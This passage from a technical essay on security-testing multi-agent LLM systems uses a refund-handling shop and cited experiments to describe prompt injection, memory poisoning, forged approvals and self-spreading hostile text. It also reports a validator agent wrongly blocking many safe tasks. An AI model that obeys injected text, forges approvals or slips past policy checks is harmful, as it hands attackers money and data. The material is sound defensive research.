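Testing one or two components isn't enough, because the damage depends on where the attack starts. Across eight network shapes, three kinds of work and five models, the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of the successful attacks on average. Li and colleagues also rank channels in advance, using the network's shape and some harmless runs. In customer service, the top tenth of their ranking covered 33.9% of successful attacks, compared with 15.5% for a random tenth. That helps a team decide what to test first, but two thirds of the attacks still came through the other channels. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) also varies the starting point, placing malicious agents at both the edge and the centre of the network.

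A system that refuses everything would pass a test that only looked for harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sets three conditions for passing: the layer that enforces the rule must deny the ordinary identity, the authorised identity must be able to complete the operation, and neighbouring destructive actions must remain unavailable. For the shop, the payments service has to refuse the substitute's false refund, pay a legitimate one, and give the substitute no way to raise the refund limit. A refusal by the billing agent's model wouldn't count, because the model might give a different answer next time.

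### Compromise without harm

A control can block the harmful action but leave the component compromised. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested self-spreading text on agents built with the OpenClaw framework. It scripted some parts of the attack, such as the first infection, and measured only the agents' own decisions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a filter could stop the harmful command while the hostile text stayed in an agent's startup file and kept spreading. Such an agent does no harm until someone gives it a new permission or the text uses a tool that the filter allows. In all 90 persistence trials, the text survived five restarts.

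A tester needs one measure for compromise and another for harm. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measured the two separately, using 128 scenarios and five small models. After a model had read hostile text, the testbed saved the model's next request and sent it unchanged to a service under each of four kinds of authorisation. One allowed any action on any resource, and the other three limited both the actions and the resources.

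The models made 2,054 requests that were outside their task. The service carried out 1,649 of them under the broad authorisation and none under the narrow ones. Each request was the same under every authorisation, so chance differences in what the models requested can't explain the result. The other 405 requests failed even under the broad authorisation, so crediting the narrow ones with stopping all 2,054 would overstate their effect.

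Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit should produce a result of zero. The limits also didn't stop a permitted action from being repeated. In an earlier pilot, a model made a legitimate payment twice, which a rule about actions and resources doesn't forbid. The shop's substitutes should therefore repeat permitted actions as well as attempt forbidden ones.

### The four-agent experiment

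*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment close to a hostile-component test. The system has four agents. A Supervisor, which is a fixed program, passes each task to a Researcher that gathers information, a Validator that reviews the proposed action and an Executor that carries it out. The actions affect a sandboxed database made from the headers of 1,000 Enron emails, so the researchers could check whether the data had changed.

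The test used 60 tasks covering 13 types of action, with 36 labelled safe and 24 unsafe. Each task was run with three random seeds, always on Gemma 4 31B at temperature 0, which minimizes variation in the model's output.

The Executor can apply two checks. The first requires a signed token that is valid for one task and one use. The second is a policy check, in which a program works out for itself whether the action is permitted, without relying on the Validator's approval. The researchers compared runs with both checks off and both on, under two attacks:

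- In memory poisoning, a hostile routine takes the Validator's place and forges an approval. It also holds the signing key, so it can produce a valid token.
- In the document attack, the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely claims the action already has approval. The Validator then reviews the Researcher's summary without knowing where it came from.

Safin and colleagues report two main measures, both for the unsafe tasks. The Judgment Bypass Rate is the share of attacked trials in which the Validator's genuine review didn't happen or was overridden by the attacker's claim. In the document attack, a bypass means that the Validator approved an unsafe task. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carried out. The last column of the table covers the safe tasks.

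| Attack | Executor's checks | Bypassed judgement | Unsafe actions | Safe tasks wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Document, with a filter | On | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The first two rows contain the main result. The Validator was equally compromised in both, but no unsafe action went through with the checks on.

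The 100% for bypassed judgement isn't a finding, because the researchers built the bypass in by writing a hostile routine that never calls the model. The condition assumes the Validator has failed completely and tests what comes after it, which is the right design for a question about containment. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether a poisoned memory can fool a reviewing agent.

The researchers then tried each check separately, with one seed. The signed token alone gave no protection, because the attacker held the signing key. The policy check alone stopped the attack as completely as both checks together. A signature shows that someone with the key approved an action, but not that the action is allowed. Signed tokens should still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the experiment didn't test this. In the shop, an attacker who controlled the authorization server would be in the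 same position, and only the payments service's own checks would still help.

The result of zero unsafe actions depends on the policy being right. The main policy copied the researchers' grading labels, so it could hardly fail. The researchers repeated the test with a hand-written list of permitted actions and resources that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action went through. However, they wrote the tasks and both policies themselves, and a shop's real refund rules would be less tidy.

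The document attack caused no unsafe action even with the checks off, so it provides no evidence that the checks work. However, the Validator treated the forged approval as suspicious and blocked about half of the safe tasks. The share blocked fell from 59.3% with the checks off to 49.1% with them on, but the checks didn't cause this fall, because they can only stop an action that the Validator has approved. The researchers put it down to variation in the Validator's judgement, and their 95% interval for the second figure runs from 28.1% to 70.0%.

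A filter between the Researcher and the Validator helped much more. The filter, an extra call to the same model, removes claims that somebody has already approved the task. Wrongly blocked tasks fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, or from 53 to 8 in 108 trials.

With the filter on, the Validator approved an unsafe task in 3 of 72 trials, compared with none before. Safin and colleagues think it had been rejecting tasks out of general suspicion and began to judge them individually once the obvious forgery was gone. The policy check stopped all three unsafe tasks. These are the only reported cases in which a model's own mistake reached that check, so there is little evidence that it catches such mistakes. The forged claims were also obvious, and a subtler attacker might get more past the filter.

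### What zero failures means

With the checks on, memory poisoning produced no unsafe action in 72 trials (24 unsafe tasks with three seeds each). The true rate could still be above zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 72 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 4.1%. At a true rate of 4.1%, one such experiment in twenty would still finish without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons, 3/n, for series of n patients when n is more than 30. For 72 trials, the shortcut gives 4.2%.

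The formula is necessary because the standard error, the usual basis for a margin of error, doesn't work when the count is zero, as Bland points out in *Detecting a single event*. Resampling the results fails too. Hagverdiyev's intervals for the narrow limits, which came from resampling, had a width of zero because every result was the same.

But the 72 trials weren't independent, because they were the same 24 tasks run three times. Both measures were identical for all three seeds. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that a group whose results always agree counts as one observation. With 24 observations instead of 72, the upper limit is 11.7%, which is the safer figure to use.

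Repeated runs of the same task often agree in other agent tests as well. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) treats the task as its unit for this reason, and reports that intervals that treat each attempt as the unit are typically about 1.5 times narrower. *Position* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points.

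| Distinct tasks, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Testing more tasks lowers the limit, but the limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. An attacker doesn't pick tasks at random and will look for the one that the policy's author forgot. If a check consists of fixed rules, reading them to look for exceptions may uncover more than another thousand runs would. The runs are more useful for finding out whether every refund actually goes through the check.

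### The audit of 44 evaluations

Test results from different systems are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found, among other gaps, that most lacked the comparisons needed to show whether a connection mattered.

Forty-two of the works test an attack or a failure, but only 16 of those also test a defence. The literature is therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to which defences work.

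Thirteen works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events. Suppose the shop's tester runs a hostile page ten times. The support agent obeys it in four runs, and in two of those the billing agent pays. The success rate is 40% if success means that the first agent obeyed, and 20% if it means that money left the shop. It is 30% if the tester counts compromised agents, because each run involves two agents and 6 of the 20 were compromised. Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit and the event each time, and measuring each stage when the claim is about spread.

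Twenty of the works examined full execution traces, another 20 examined the agents' messages or actions, and the remaining four examined only outcomes. Only 18 give the exact number of agents. Thirty-one have identifiable code, data or other materials, though reusing these on another system may take extra work.

The experiment by Safin and colleagues does well on some of these points because it reports compromise, harm and wrongly blocked work separately. But it keeps the four agents connected in the same way throughout, so it can't show whether dividing the work among them made the system safer or less safe.

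Nearly all the audited works also keep the set of agents fixed, so they are of little use to a team that adds tools every month. Such a team should repeat its own tests whenever it adds a component or a permission.

### The shop after the controls

The controls change the original nine-arrow map, and testers can use the new map to predict the results of a hostile-component test. The first change replaces free text to the billing agent with typed messages and stops that agent from reading notes in the memory store. This removes the arrows to the billing agent from the support agent and the memory store.

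The second change is that the payments service independently confirms, before it pays, that the customer requested the refund on the website, that the order is hers, that the amount is right and that nobody has refunded the order already. This removes the arrow from the billing agent to payments.

| Start | Original reach | No free text to the billing agent | With the payments check as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
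| Web reader | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ticket server | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gateway | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Support agent | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory store | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Billing agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Email server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Components that can affect payments | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The first change lowers the mean reach by more than a third, but the gateway still reaches five components because it has its own arrow to the billing agent. Only the payments check blocks the path from the billing agent to the money.

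The mean is a poor guide to which control matters more. The payments check protects the money from every component on the map, while the first change leaves two that can still reach it. Yet the mean would be 2.0 with the payments check alone and 1.75 with the first change alone, which makes the payments check look worse.

"Removed" here means that the attacker can no longer choose the order, the amount or the recipient. A customer who falsely claims that a kettle is broken may still get a refund, so a stricter map would keep a thin arrow for that case.

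The check also has to be a fixed program that reads only the order database and the website's own request log. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a security monitor for agents, warns that a decision-maker that reads untrusted content is itself a target for prompt injection. If the check were a second model, its answers would also come through the same gateway.

On the fuller map, which includes the return traffic, the mean falls less, from 4 to 3 with the first change and to 2.75 with both. The billing agent can still affect four other components because it writes notes that the support agent reads. Giving the two agents separate memory stores would remove that route.

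After all these changes, email is still exposed on both maps. A hostile page can reach the support agent and, through it, the email server, and so can the gateway. Giving each agent its own gateway would reduce the largest reach on the simpler map from 4 to 3, but the support agent's gateway could still cause a false email.

The gateway is the best component to replace first, because it has the largest reach after the changes and its substitute is simple to build. The substitute only has to return prepared replies that tell the billing agent to order refunds the rules forbid. If the payments service refuses these refunds on 299 different orders, the shop can estimate that the failure rate is below about 1% for orders of that kind. A single payment would mean the map still lacks an arrow.
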